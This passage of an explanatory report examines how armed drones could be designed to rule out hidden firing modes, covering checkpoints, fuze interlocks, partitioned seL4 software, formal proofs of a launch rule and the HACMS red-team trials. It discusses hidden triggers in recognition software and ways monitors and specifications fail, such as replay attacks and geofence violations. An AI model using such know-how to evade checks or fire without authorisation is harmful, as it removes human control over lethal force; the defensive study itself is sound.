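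The ethical governor, proposed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, is meant for weapons that choose their own targets. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, describes it as a bottleneck that suppresses lethal responses generated by the rest of the software if they break the rules. That is the right position for a checkpoint, but the governor has to decide whether an attack is lawful. This can depend on who is a combatant and how much harm to civilians is proportionate, and a program that decides such questions is unlikely to be small enough to analyse completely.

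Musandu objects to the governor on nearly opposite grounds. He thinks it slows the weapon down, may block many legitimate attacks, and cannot learn, so people have to adjust it. Being unable to learn is a merit in a checkpoint, because a component that rewrites itself soon stops being the one that engineers analysed. In his alternative, the weapon builds a "codified key" from its own sensor data. The key records the target's identity, the time, and whether the target seems hostile, and it activates one of a set of rules. One rule forbids the attack, another has the weapon invite a human operator to carry it out, and a third lets the weapon attack after it has learned from observation that the target is hostile. If a key activates two rules at once, the weapon cancels both and waits for a new key. Although the key looks much like an authorisation, it offers little protection against a hidden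 mode in the machine that will fire, because that same machine issues it.

The newest proposal is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which was published in November. Most of the paper is about commercial AI agents, but one chapter covers defence. Officers would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan partly as machine-readable clauses, and a register would link each weapon system to the defence organisation responsible for it. A checkpoint, which the paper calls a "legal interlock", would test each act against the clauses beforehand and then allow it, deny it or refer it to a person. On a drone, the clauses needed when it is out of radio contact would run on a dedicated chip, so that a refusal takes effect in hardware.

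Under the proposal, an armed force could also require more than one approval for certain classes of engagement, for example from a commander and a legal officer. Each officer's system would hold one share of a credential, and the weapon could fire only once both had contributed their shares. In a simplified example, the credential is the digit 7, the commander's share is 9 and the legal officer's is 8. The shares add up to 17, whose last digit is the credential. Someone who knows only the 9 learns nothing about the credential, because the other share could be any digit, which leaves every credential from 0 to 9 equally likely. Joint approval stops one compromised computer or one rogue officer, but like the SGR-A1's two-person requirement, it fails against a superior's order.

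There is little evidence so far that the scheme works. Its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They describe their statements about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification and an explicit account of the threats. Simulations are under way, but the team has not yet published the results or measured delays from the checks. Most of the authors also work for a company that has applied for patents on the architecture.

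Of these ideas, only the reference monitor has a long record of use, and that record is in computers. The run-time monitor has a published standard, but it covers flying, not firing. Arkin has published part of his source code, according to Musandu, which suggests a prototype at most. Mittelsteadt's zones and the military side of Autonomy Under Law are only proposals. Mittelsteadt also thinks the subsystems of current weapons are often too interconnected to divide into zones, so checkpoints of his kind would probably have to be built into new designs. For now, the claim that an armed drone can have a checkpoint on every path is an inference from computer security.

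### Paths the designer forgot

A list of the paths to a launch includes only those its compilers thought of, so reviewers who start from the software can never be quite sure they have found them all. They do better if they start from the missile, trace the wires that feed its firing circuit, and check that all of them run through the checkpoint. If all the wires do, a software path that the reviewers missed still ends at the checkpoint. This is a strong reply for a drone that launches missiles, but it turns the first premise into a claim about wiring, which only the hardware can make true.

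This reply is weaker for a drone that dives into its target. Engineers can trace the warhead's firing circuit, but the airframe can kill someone even if the warhead never fires. If an unarmed drone sends coordinates to an automatic gun, the checkpoint has to be at the gun. A missile with its own guidance computer and seeker can turn towards something else after passing the checkpoint. Musandu recommends fitting his switch to missiles as well as the aircraft that carry them, and the same advice would apply to a checkpoint.

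### Delay and lost links

Mittelsteadt accepts that a bottleneck may reduce performance somewhat, and Musandu considers a bottleneck the last thing anyone would want in a weapon that has to react quickly. A small processor can typically verify a signature in milliseconds, and comparing a few numbers takes far less time. The radio link is slower. A signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator travels at least 72,000 kilometres, which takes about a quarter of a second at the speed of light. The video and the authorisation each have to make that trip, so the link adds about half a second, and the operator needs longer than that to look at the picture. These delays matter little when the target is a parked truck, but they rule out individual authorisation for a tank's active protection system. Such a system can still have a checkpoint, but somebody has to authorise its shots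 in advance.

The risk of losing contact gives designers another reason to make the same choice. Under the Department of Defense guide, a drone that unexpectedly loses contact for a set time should return to a safe state. This fits the checkpoint design, since a drone that receives no authorisations cannot fire, but commanders have reason to object because an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming its radio. Blycha and colleagues would let the drone continue under the clauses it received before launch, until it reaches the limits those clauses set on area, time and type of target.

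The drawback is that nobody can call the drone back while the link is down, because a cancellation takes effect only when it arrives. Until then, only the time limit can end the authority to fire. An operator who changes their mind may have to wait three minutes with the authorisation in the example, or six hours with a six-hour one. Joint approval has the same difficulty, because two officers cannot approve a shot while the link is down. They would have to approve it before launch, when neither can see the target.

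### Target classes and false pictures

Authorisations given in advance can be so broad that they leave very little to check at the checkpoint. The Department of Defense advises that autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorised human has "predefined". The definition might be any tank inside a square 20 kilometres on a side during the next six hours. Multiplying area by time gives a crude comparison with the authorisation for the truck. The truck's circle covers about 0.07 square kilometres for a twentieth of an hour, or 0.0035. The square covers 400 square kilometres for six hours, or 2,400, which is nearly 700,000 times as much.

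The checkpoint also cannot verify that the target is a tank. It receives a label from the recognition software, and a hidden trigger in that software could label a bus as a tank. To rule this out, engineers would have to search the neural network, which the checkpoint was meant to make unnecessary. The checkpoint can still limit the damage by enforcing the boundary of the square and the six-hour limit, and if the operator issues two one-time numbers, it will allow only two shots. A neighbouring state might value having these limits in a declaration, but they are a much weaker assurance than one that an operator has picked out each target.

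False sensor data can defeat even a narrow authorisation. Suppose the trigger is in the camera software and makes it show a truck where there is a bus. The operator authorises the shot in good faith, and the command passes every check. Blycha and colleagues would have the weapon refuse sensor data whose hash or recorded origin does not match. That would expose an image altered after the camera software had hashed it, but not one that was false when the software produced it. Musandu says designers must anticipate attacks that result from deception or tampering, but does not claim that his switch would stop them.

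This drone has no hidden mode under the definition, because it went from armed to engaging on a declared command from its operator, as its owner said it would. The checkpoint worked as designed, and the people on the bus were still killed. The remedy has to come from outside the checkpoint. A second camera from another supplier, with its own route to the operator's screen, would at least force an attacker to plant such a trigger twice.

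## Physical interlocks that withhold the means to fire

A checkpoint refuses a shot by withholding a signal, which works only if the missile cannot fire without that signal. An interlock is meant to guarantee this. Weapon engineers have built interlocks for about a century, mainly to protect soldiers from their own ammunition. Their experience applies only partly when the weapon's owner wants it to fire.

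### Two locks in a fuze

A fuze sets off a warhead at the right moment and, until then, prevents it from exploding in the depot, the truck or the gun. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) reports that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that their warheads were prone to explode unintentionally. Redington, a US Army fuze engineer, says that during the Second World War designers began to require two independent conditions for arming, and that the deaths of soldiers and civilians led to most of today's rules.

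Version E of the American standard, MIL-STD-1316 (reprinted by Integrated Publishing), requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming by itself. A different "environment", meaning a physical condition that the fuze senses, must release each feature, and at least one of these conditions must normally occur after the munition has started to move. In an artillery shell, for example, the violent push in the barrel can release one lock and the shell's spin can release the other. A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but does not spin, so the second lock holds. The standard also forbids any fuze that a person could arm by hand once it is assembled, and requires a delay so that the munition is a safe distance away before it arms.

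MIL-STD-1316F replaced version E in 2017. Janow (2012), then chair of the Army's fuze safety board, previewed the new rules in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. Janow explained that a fuze may arm only after sensing environments during and after launch, and that its safety features must work in isolation from the munition's other processes. Any part that designers cannot isolate counts as part of the fuze and must meet the same standard.

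*Fuze Safety Design Quiz* considers a proposal to arm a fuze after the munition's guidance processor confirms an acceleration of ten times gravity for eight seconds. The quiz rejects the proposal, partly because the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. Requiring direct sensing is also useful against hidden modes, because a concealed program in the guidance processor could falsely report the acceleration but could not produce it while the missile hung under the wing.

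However, if a hidden trigger launches the missile, the fuze senses the same acceleration as in an authorised launch, and it arms. The two locks therefore protect the people who handle the missile, but not anyone a secret mode would fire it at.

### Firing power and consent

An interlock can prevent the launch itself only if it sits in the circuit that ignites the missile's motor. On crewed aircraft, a master-arm switch in the cockpit disconnects the weapons from the trigger, so bumping the trigger fires nothing. In a separate step called release consent, the pilot holds down a button to permit the release, and a computer then chooses the exact moment.

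An accident on the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal* shows how such safeguards can fail. On 29 July 1967, a rocket fired by itself from a fighter parked on the deck, and the fires and explosions that followed killed 134 people. Navy investigators traced the launch to an electrical surge as the pilot switched the aircraft to its own power. A safety pin in the launcher and a rule that crews connect the firing cable only just before take-off should each have prevented the launch. But the pin was missing, and the crew had connected the cable early to launch aircraft faster.

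The Department of Defense guide to uncrewed systems recommends similar precautions. Besides isolating firing power, designers should include at least two independent safety features, each of which blocks a launch whether or not anyone has commanded it. Crews should load weapons as late as possible. In the department's example, a defensive weapon's recognition software mistakes a false radar image for a target, and the weapon could fire by accident if nobody had isolated its power.

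A drone's pilot consents to firing by radio from a control station, and an electrically operated switch on the drone then closes the firing circuit. If the mission computer operates this switch, the "master arm" is only software, and a trigger hidden in that computer can close the switch. Only the checkpoint should be able to operate it.

A still simpler interlock is a pin that the ground crew leaves in the launcher before a surveillance flight. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, warned that in the worst case a cyberattack could take control of an autonomous weapon. The attacker could then send the drone any command, but neither the attacker nor the owner's hidden software could remove the pin in flight. However, the commander cannot use the missile if an enemy appears, and the assurance lasts only until someone next prepares the drone for flight.

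The guide also advises including a separate "back door" for aborting a mission without going through the AI. This bypass is harmless if it can only disconnect firing power, but it is a possible firing channel if the same wires can also reconnect that power.

### Programmable chips in safety features

Many fuzes now use electronic logic instead of springs and weights, which brings some of software's problems into the interlock. *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) summarises a manual on this from the Pentagon's working group on fuze standards. Under the manual, logic devices in safety features must not be reprogrammable, and designers must use the least complex device that can practically do the job. If every safety feature depends on logic, at least two must use different kinds of device, and the manual advises building one from separate simple components where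 practical. Power should reach the safety logic as late as possible, because an electronic fuze without power is safe.

Hughes chooses simple devices to avoid "unintentional and/or unrecognized modes of operation". The manual also requires engineers to disclose, document and analyse every function in the chip, including those they do not use, and treats undocumented functions as unacceptable. This is close to a ban on hidden modes, although its purpose is to prevent accidents. A manufacturer that deliberately hides a function will also leave it out of the documents, so the rule works only if someone can find it.

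If only the safety logic is fixed, a weapon can comply with both the ban on reprogramming and the American directive's requirement that engineers be able to correct it quickly. Engineers can then update the recognition software every week without touching the parts that withhold firing power.

Redington describes how to analyse such a weapon without trusting its software. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, and assign a probability to each failure. Following guidance from the Army's fuze safety board, they give software a failure probability of around 100 per cent. They can still pass the design if a reliable physical gate must also fail before an accident can happen. If the software always fails and the gate fails once in a million times, the probability of an accident is 1 × 0.000001, or one in a million.

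Assuming that the software always fails also covers malicious software, as long as the software cannot open the gate. This is the best support in weapon engineering for the first premise. But nobody has published figures on how well these gates resist sabotage, and the probabilities in a fault tree are estimates of accidental failure.

The safety boards that review fuzes need to know in detail how each one works, a requirement Redington calls "no secret sauce". So armed forces already accept close inspection of their interlocks, though only by their own reviewers.

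### Codes and keys for nuclear weapons

Integrated Publishing's *MIL-STD-1316E* excludes nuclear weapons, which have their own safety systems. An accident nearly defeated those systems in January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The break-up and fall resembled an intentional release closely enough to complete several steps in one bomb's arming sequence. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

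Coded locks address a different hazard, a person who has the weapon but no permission to use it. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting permissive action links to nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were held by allied forces. These devices prevent arming until someone enters a code that a higher authority holds. No unauthorised nuclear explosion is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that the locks work, because nobody outside the governments concerned knows how often anyone has tried to bypass them.

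A code stops only people who do not know it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, claimed that for years the launch code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, because commanders feared that a real code would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the Air Force had made its own lock useless without changing any hardware.

The Thor nuclear missiles that the United States stationed in England from 1959 to 1963 could be fired only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key, so neither government could fire them alone. The equivalent for a surveillance drone would be to give a neighbouring state one of the keys to its firing circuit. Allies might agree to this, but a government that feared an attack from that neighbour would not, because the neighbour could stop the drone from firing by refusing to turn its key.

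### The arithmetic of two locks

If two interlocks each fail once in 1,000 missions and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same mission is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Locks often share weaknesses, though. Janow gives the example of heat that makes two components fail at once. Redington recalls certified components that failed because the "pass" mark from their inspection had damaged them. On the *Forrestal*, pressure to launch aircraft faster could weaken several safeguards at once.

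Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of each lock's failures come from a cause that opens both. Over 100 million missions, the first lock fails 100,000 times. In 5,000 of these, the shared cause opens the second lock too. In the other 95,000, the second lock fails only by coincidence, with a probability of 0.00095, which adds about 90 cases. Both locks therefore fail on about 5,090 missions, or 5 in 100,000, instead of the 100 missions expected if they failed independently. A third lock would prevent nearly all of the 90 coincidental double failures from releasing the weapon, but none of the 5,000 with a shared cause if that cause opened the third lock as well.

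The requirements that Redington presents limit the calculated probability that a fuze arms before launch to one in a million. The independent pair only just meets this limit, and the pair with the shared cause exceeds it by a factor of about fifty.

Both figures measure the chance of an accident, so they don't apply when the owner deliberately opens both locks. The locks are designed to open on the owner's order and do so nearly every time. Suppose a neighbouring state thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner will secretly order an attack on a given mission. The chance that both locks open is then about 1.0001 per cent if they are independent and 1.005 per cent if they share a cause. Making accidents fifty times less likely makes almost no difference to the neighbour, whose risk depends on the owner's intentions.

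### A surveillance drone with nothing to fire

The owner can give a much stronger assurance by building a surveillance version with no weapon mount, firing wires or munition. There is then no firing circuit for a hidden trigger to close, so nobody has to examine the neural network to establish that the drone cannot launch a missile.

Inspectors can also see that these parts are missing. A missile like the Hellfire, which many armed drones carry, weighs nearly 50 kilograms, so the wing needs a strong attachment point to carry it. A cable also has to run from that point to something that can send a firing pulse. An inspector can open the wing panels, follow each cable to its end and look into any compartment large enough for a munition. This is easier than finding a hidden program in millions of lines of code, because a drone has only a few places that could hold a missile. The owner would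 also have to fit a missile physically, whereas it can send new software by radio in seconds.

This assurance is limited even on the day of the inspection. A small drone might carry a grenade on a camera bracket, so an inspector would learn less from the absence of a purpose-built mount. Any drone can also injure someone without carrying a weapon, by flying into them.

### How quickly an owner can add weapons

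The usual objection to withholding parts is that an owner can add them later, as the United States did with the Predator. The Predator entered service in the 1990s as an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The Air Force decided in 2000 to arm it, fired a Hellfire from one in a test in February 2001, and was using armed Predators in Afghanistan by that October. The first conversion took more than a year because engineers had to work out how to do it. With a working design and a stock of parts, they can convert more aircraft of the same type much faster.

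Small drones are even easier to arm. The U.S. Army's *Small drone live-fire sorties accelerate Army drone dominance* describes the Skyraider, a small drone that an Army brigade developed with help from the Army's Armaments Center. In August 2025 a soldier demonstrated that it could destroy other drones in flight with a crowd-control munition. The Skyraider shows that a military unit can put an available munition on a simple airframe, although it was not a converted surveillance drone. MilitarySpot reports that the Armaments Center has also developed a low-recoil 5.56 mm gun for drones and is working on a safe-and-arm device that manufacturers could build into existing munitions.

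American policy now aims to make adding munitions to drones routine. DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026) quotes Ben Harris, who runs an industry consortium of more than 1,200 organisations. He wants a common standard for mounting munitions on drones, comparable to the rail on which soldiers attach sights to their rifles. He expects the government to insist on safety and manufacturers to complain when this slows production, and he thinks modified versions of existing systems could be ready in 12 months. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a presentation from the Army's fuze management office, reports that troops are asking for modular payloads that fit any drone. It also cites a July 2025 order that gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. If a common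 mount is adopted, a soldier could perhaps arm a surveillance drone in minutes.

The value of an unarmed version therefore depends on how long the conversion takes compared with the time between inspections. If inspectors come every 90 days and the conversion takes 10 days, the owner could have an undeclared armed drone for up to 80 days before the next inspection. If the conversion takes six months, inspectors would probably find it half-finished. Designers can lengthen the job by leaving out attachment points, spare electrical power and space for cables, so that adding a missile means rebuilding the wing. They can do little to slow the conversion of a quadcopter that can lift any two-kilogram load.

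### Weapons that strike with their own body

A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes there. A loitering munition first circles over an area while it or its operator looks for a target. Both attack by diving, so designers have to control more than a firing circuit.

Safety guidance has been slow to cover these weapons. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), the predecessor of the 2021 guide, defined an unmanned system as one "designed to return or be recoverable" and excluded missiles. This definition left out drones built only for one-way flights.

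The two locks of a conventional fuze suit these weapons poorly. A quadcopter takes off gently and does not spin like a shell, so the fuze has little to sense at launch. Even if both locks work correctly, they may open hours before anyone has chosen a target. The weapon would then patrol with a live warhead, and the fuze could not distinguish an authorised dive from a secret one. The drone also has to become safe again before it lands if the operator calls off the attack.

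Designers can add a lock that opens only on a late command from the operator and closes again when the operator cancels. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list new American guidelines for remotely controlled fuzes on lethal drones, which cover safe recovery, and a related NATO standard that was due for ratification in September 2026. Because this lock depends on a radio message rather than a physical condition, it is only as trustworthy as the checkpoint that verifies the message and the wiring between the checkpoint and the lock.

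An interlock on the warhead still greatly reduces the damage a hidden mode could do. A 200-kilogram drone diving at 50 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 200 × 50² = 250,000 joules. If it carries 40 kilograms of explosive, which releases about 4.2 million joules per kilogram, the explosion adds 168 million joules, roughly 670 times as much. Without the explosion, the drone could hardly destroy a building or a tank, so a government would have less reason to build in a hidden mode that lets it dive without authorisation.

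The dive itself could still kill the people in a car, and any remaining fuel could burn. An interlock can't prevent this by disconnecting the steering, because the drone needs it to stay in the air, so a run-time monitor has to stop unauthorised dives.

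## Separating surveillance software from firing software, and proving the separation

A run-time monitor and most of a checkpoint are software. On a real drone they would share a computer, or at least a cable, with much larger programs that nobody can check completely. The second premise of the argument for prevention by design is that these other programs can influence the checkpoint only through declared messages. The evidence for this premise comes from research on operating systems and from a US programme in which professional attackers tried to break into two aircraft. Neither involved firing a weapon, so the results apply to weapons only by analogy.

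### Partitions and non-interference

A partition is a part of the computer system that can affect other parts only through declared channels. On the surveillance drone, one partition would hold the camera, target recognition and navigation software. Another would hold the checkpoint and the software that drives the firing circuit. The only channel from the first to the second might carry aim points.

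Non-interference is the exact form of this requirement. It means that, for any sequence of messages from the surveillance partition, the firing partition does exactly the same thing whatever program sent them. For example, the surveillance partition might run its normal software on one flight and send an aim point 4,230 metres east and 7,340 metres north of the reference mark. On a second flight, somebody has replaced that software with a hostile program, which tries to rewrite the checkpoint's list of keys but sends the same aim point. Under non-interference, the firing partition behaves identically on both flights.

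The hostile program can still change how the checkpoint responds by sending a different aim point, so engineers need a second proof that covers what the firing partition does with the messages it receives.

### A rule for every launch

The firing partition has to obey one rule: no engagement without an earlier, unused, valid authorisation. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In the four-state drone (off, surveillance, armed, engaging), an accepted arm command can serve as the authorisation. A launch uses it up and a disarm command cancels it. The rule is then:

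G ( launch → Y ( (¬launch ∧ ¬disarm) S arm ) )

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if this, then that", and Y means "one step earlier". The signs ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". S means "since", so *p* S *q* is true if *q* happened at some step and *p* has been true at every step after it. The whole formula means that whenever the drone launches a missile, it must have accepted an arm command beforehand, with no launch or disarm in between.

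The declared drone has infinitely many possible histories, because an operator could arm and disarm it any number of times. One argument covers them all, by showing that whenever the drone is armed, it has accepted an arm command that is still unused. This is true when the drone enters the armed state, because it can enter only by accepting an arm command. It stays true while the drone remains armed, because a fire or disarm command takes the drone out of that state and any other input changes nothing. Only one of the six declared steps launches a missile, and that step starts from the armed state. The rule therefore holds for the declared drone however long it runs. A formal proof is the same kind of argument about a much larger machine, written so that a computer can check it.

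The argument fails once the undeclared launch from surveillance on the trigger *t* is added, because this launch does not start from the armed state. Two inputs, "switch on" and *t*, are then enough to break the rule. A model checker, a program that searches for violations automatically, would report that sequence as a counterexample.

The rule is easy to get slightly wrong, for instance by leaving out the word "unused". The table follows the altered drone through five inputs.

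| Step | Input | Missile launched | Any earlier arm command | Unused arm command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | switch on | no | no | no |
| 2 | arm | no | no | no |
| 3 | fire | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | missile away | no | yes | no |
| 5 | *t* | yes | yes | no |

The launch at step 5 breaks the full rule but satisfies a weaker rule that requires only an arm command at some earlier time. If a drone's only fault were a launch like this one, engineers could correctly prove that the drone follows the weaker rule and still miss the hidden mode.

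### What the seL4 proofs establish

If the two partitions run on separate computers, inspectors can look at the cable between them. If they share a processor, the operating system has to keep them apart. The best-known candidate is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the processor. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts its size at about 10,000 lines of code and the proof that it is correct at about 480,000 lines. Its makers estimate that they spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct, and another nine improving their proof tools.

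The central proof shows that the kernel's code behaves only as its specification describes. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory, a device or a message channel only if it holds a "capability", an unforgeable permission for that object. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports further proofs that no program can gain more access than the system's access policy gives it, or change data the policy does not let it change. If the camera software's only permission is to send messages to the checkpoint, it can affect the checkpoint's message buffer and whether the checkpoint is waiting or running, but not the checkpoint's program or list of keys. Another proof, which requires stricter settings, establishes a form of non-interference, meaning that no program can learn anything about another without explicit permission.

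The kernel and its proofs are public. This eases a problem with Mittelsteadt's scheme of open and closed zones, where he expected states to keep the operating system secret. Speed is not much of an obstacle. Fisher and colleagues report that a one-way message takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel. At one gigahertz, 227 cycles take less than a quarter of a microsecond.

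The proofs depend on the processor working as its designers describe, so a flawed chip could invalidate them. A camera that writes pictures directly into memory could also overwrite the checkpoint unless a separate hardware unit restricts where the camera can write.

Configuration is another source of error. A running system can contain tens of thousands of objects and permissions, and a single wrong permission could give the camera software access to the firing circuit. The seL4 researchers therefore built a tool that takes a diagram of the system's parts and connections and generates both the settings and a proof that they match the diagram. At start-up, a program with access to all the memory applies these settings. By 2018 the researchers had proved that a precise model of this program applies them correctly, but not that its code does. At that time the full chain of proofs, down to the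 machine code, was up to date for only one family of processors, ARMv7.

The proofs do not cover timing, so one program could in principle signal to another without sending a message, by varying how busy it keeps the processor. This would matter if the firing partition contained a hidden program waiting for the signal. But if engineers have also proved that the firing partition obeys the launch rule on every input, such a signal cannot trigger an unauthorised launch.

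### Two aircraft and a red team

The main practical test of these ideas was the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid engineers to rebuild the software of several vehicles and a separate "red team" to attack the vehicles before and after the rebuild. The two aircraft among them were a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly with or without a pilot.

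The red team had the design documents, the source code, and six weeks for each assessment. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, describes the team's methods in general terms. The testers looked for inputs that the software failed to check, commands it accepted without proof of who had sent them, information leaks, and ways to overload or crash it.

The red team connected to the original quadcopter in flight, shut out its operator and took over the controls. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised the original software on the Little Bird helicopter in less than an hour. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

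In the first phase, the engineers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it drops any malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually acts on any genuine message that reaches it. The second property is also useful in a weapon, because a drone that never fires would still satisfy the launch rule. The red team spent six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

The second phase tested separation. The engineers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the computer into two partitions. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground station. The other ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, with an unverified camera program. The engineers gave the red team administrator's rights inside the Linux partition, so the attackers could run any code they wanted there. An attacker who had planted a trigger in a drone's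 camera software would start from much the same position. After six weeks, the red team had not escaped from the partition or disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test, the red team attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and completely disabled the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying.

The third phase added attacks from insiders and suppliers. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who did not touch the controls. The attacks during the flight used a virus from a USB device, designed to spread through the mission computer, and malicious camera software, designed to change the route and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither attack affected the aircraft's safe operation.

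Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird. They first ran the helicopter's old mission software on top of seL4, then split it into partitions, and then rewrote the most important parts. Engineers can therefore divide up the software of at least one existing military aircraft, despite Mittelsteadt's doubts about current weapons. The flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

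### What the red team still found

Cofer and colleagues, who built the new software, say the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the parts they re-engineered. Draper Laboratory credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but says vulnerabilities remained at the end. The two accounts largely agree about separation, because none of the remaining problems Draper Laboratory lists is an escape from a partition.

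Some of the problems arose because the specifications did not match what the designers wanted. The red team made one aircraft violate its geofence, the monitor meant to keep it inside a set area. It was also able to make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because the designers had modelled the vehicle's braking poorly. The geofence failure matters for drones that attack by diving, since their only checkpoint may be a monitor of the same kind.

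Other weaknesses were in communications security, much of which the programme had excluded early on. Engineers who were not experts in the proof tools also sometimes thought they had stronger guarantees than they did, and built insecure systems as a result.

HACMS did not cover hardware faults, physical tampering or radio jamming. For weapons, its most important omission is misuse by the owner. Cofer and colleagues assumed that "all commands sent by an authorized user are legitimate", even a command to crash the aircraft. This is sensible for a military customer worried about hackers, but it means that the trial provides little evidence about a government that hides a firing mode from its neighbours. The separation would stop a trigger in the camera software, whoever had put it there, but not an owner who secretly added a key to the checkpoint's list.

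### An authorisation rule on a real helicopter

The HACMS rule closest to the launch rule governs who may fly the Little Bird. The helicopter follows a NATO protocol that gives each ground station a level of authority. Under Boeing's requirements, a station at level 3 can steer the camera but needs level 4 to control the flight. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes a component that receives each message, compares its type with the sender's level, and either forwards or ignores it. The engineers specified what this component and four others must do, then used a model checker to examine what follows from those specifications. One property they checked was that a navigation command reaches the flight software only if the current level is 4. A checkpoint would apply the same kind of rule to fire commands.

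To make the problem manageable, the engineers assumed in their model that one task never interrupts another and that messages never wait in a queue, although both happen on the real helicopter. They argued that the interruptions could not affect the properties they were checking, because each task takes far less time than the interval between its runs. For the queues, they claimed only that the result still gave some assurance. They also left out the search through the list of authorised stations, although on a weapon that list would be one of the first things a suspicious neighbour wanted to see.

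### After HACMS

DARPA says the tools have passed to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies. Fisher and colleagues mention studies of how to apply them to other military equipment, including networked weapon systems, but give no results for weapons. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the programme's success led Congress to direct the Department of Defense to study such methods. In August 2021, DARPA invited everyone at the DEF CON hackers' convention to attack a HACMS demonstration, and its programme manager told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded. A few days of attacks at a convention add little to the evidence from six weeks of professional work with the source code.

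Later DARPA programmes have tried to make the methods easier to use. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering worked on design tools for engineers, and the newer PROVERS programme aims to let people without specialist training maintain proofs as software changes. PROVERS's goal addresses the misuse of tools that Draper Laboratory reported. It would also help with weapons whose owners update them every few weeks, since a proof about version 5 does not automatically cover version 5.1. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and Kogtenkov, 2026) surveys verified software already in service. There still seem to be no public trials on armed drones with a real firing circuit behind the partition.

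### Where the neural network goes

Engineers cannot prove target recognition correct in the way they proved seL4 correct, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do. People can write a long but exact statement for a kernel, but one for a truck detector would have to specify which pictures show a truck. Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^(10,000) versions, which is too many to list, and nobody knows a formula that picks out the trucks. Researchers can prove narrower properties of small networks, for example that a slight change in brightness will not alter the label on a particular picture. Such a proof does not show that the label was right, or that no rare pattern in other pictures triggers a planted response.

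The solution is to run the neural network in the surveillance partition and leave it unverified. The HACMS engineers did this with their camera program, which drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour. A neural network could replace that program without a new proof of separation, because the existing proof holds for any program in that partition.

The Department of Defense's guide to uncrewed systems advises that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until somebody has validated it. This is hard to guarantee in a single large program, where any part may affect any other. With partitions, a network that has learned something new cannot change the checkpoint or the launch rule. It can still send worse aim points than before, so its owner would have to test it again, especially if a declared autonomous mode relies on its labels.

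### Whether the proof is about the right thing

The main objection to relying on proofs is that each one covers only a stated property of a model. If the property is too weak or the model is wrong, a weapon can have a valid proof and still have a hidden mode. HACMS provides several examples besides the geofence. In one, Draper Laboratory's team analysed the new code by hand and found a replay attack, in which an attacker resends an old, authentic message. The missing condition is that the message must be unused, which the weaker launch rule also omits.

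Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, offer a fairer test of the value of proofs because researchers have compared verified and unverified ones. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, used a tool that generates random programs to find 325 bugs in various C compilers. Some were in CompCert, which its author had proved correct, but these were in a part the proof did not cover and in the compiler's model of the hardware. In the part the proof covered, six years of processor time turned up none of the errors that were present in every other compiler tested. The proof held wherever its assumptions did, so people who rely on a proof should focus on checking its assumptions and the stated property.

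This is easier if the firing partition is small. Fisher and colleagues list a verified 2,000-line program, a kind of operating-system kernel, that took one person-year to develop. At seL4's rate of 1.1 person-years of proof per thousand lines, a firing partition of that size would take 2.2 person-years to prove. The Little Bird's original mission software had 87,000 lines, which would take about 96 person-years at the same rate, and the specification would be too long for anyone to review with much confidence. The launch rule for the four-state drone fits on one line. The full version, with areas, time limits and one-time numbers, might fill a few pages, and a reviewer could try to think of a bad launch that it allows.

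The specification has to be reviewed by someone who wants to find a gap in it, because a deliberate gap can remain after any number of reviews if only the owner's engineers read it. If the firing partition is small, the owner could show a neighbour's engineers the specification, the code and the proof, and let them run the proof checker on their own computers, without showing them how the drone recognises a truck.

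## What testing and code inspection can show about hidden triggers

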